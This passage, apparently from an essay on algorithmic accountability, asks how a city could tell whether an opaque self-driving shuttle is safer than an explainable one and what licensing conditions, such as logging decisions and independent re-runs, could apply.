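The city would never know the two rates exactly, though the example so far has assumed that it does. Counts of eight and twelve in a single year could easily differ by chance. For a gap of this size to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level, each model would have to drive about 48 million kilometres, which would take a full fleet nearly five years. A major software update during that time would make some of the evidence obsolete.

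Several of the positions favour the opaque shuttle only if it is safer. Until the city has evidence that it is, the two models perform equally well as far as anyone can tell. Rudin's ban would then rule out the opaque one, and London could not object that this sacrifices accuracy, because no loss would have been demonstrated. Without a reliable difference in safety, the city should choose the model that gives better explanations.

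The comparison with the buses is easier, because about 7.5 million kilometres by each would be enough to distinguish 0.8 from 2.0. A full fleet could provide that evidence in nine months. If the opaque shuttle is the only one on offer, the city would have good reason to license it with conditions. The company would have to keep every software version and the inputs to each manoeuvre, re-run disputed decisions for an independent investigator, and answer to anyone the shuttle injures. The licence could also expire when an explainable model matches the shuttle's record.
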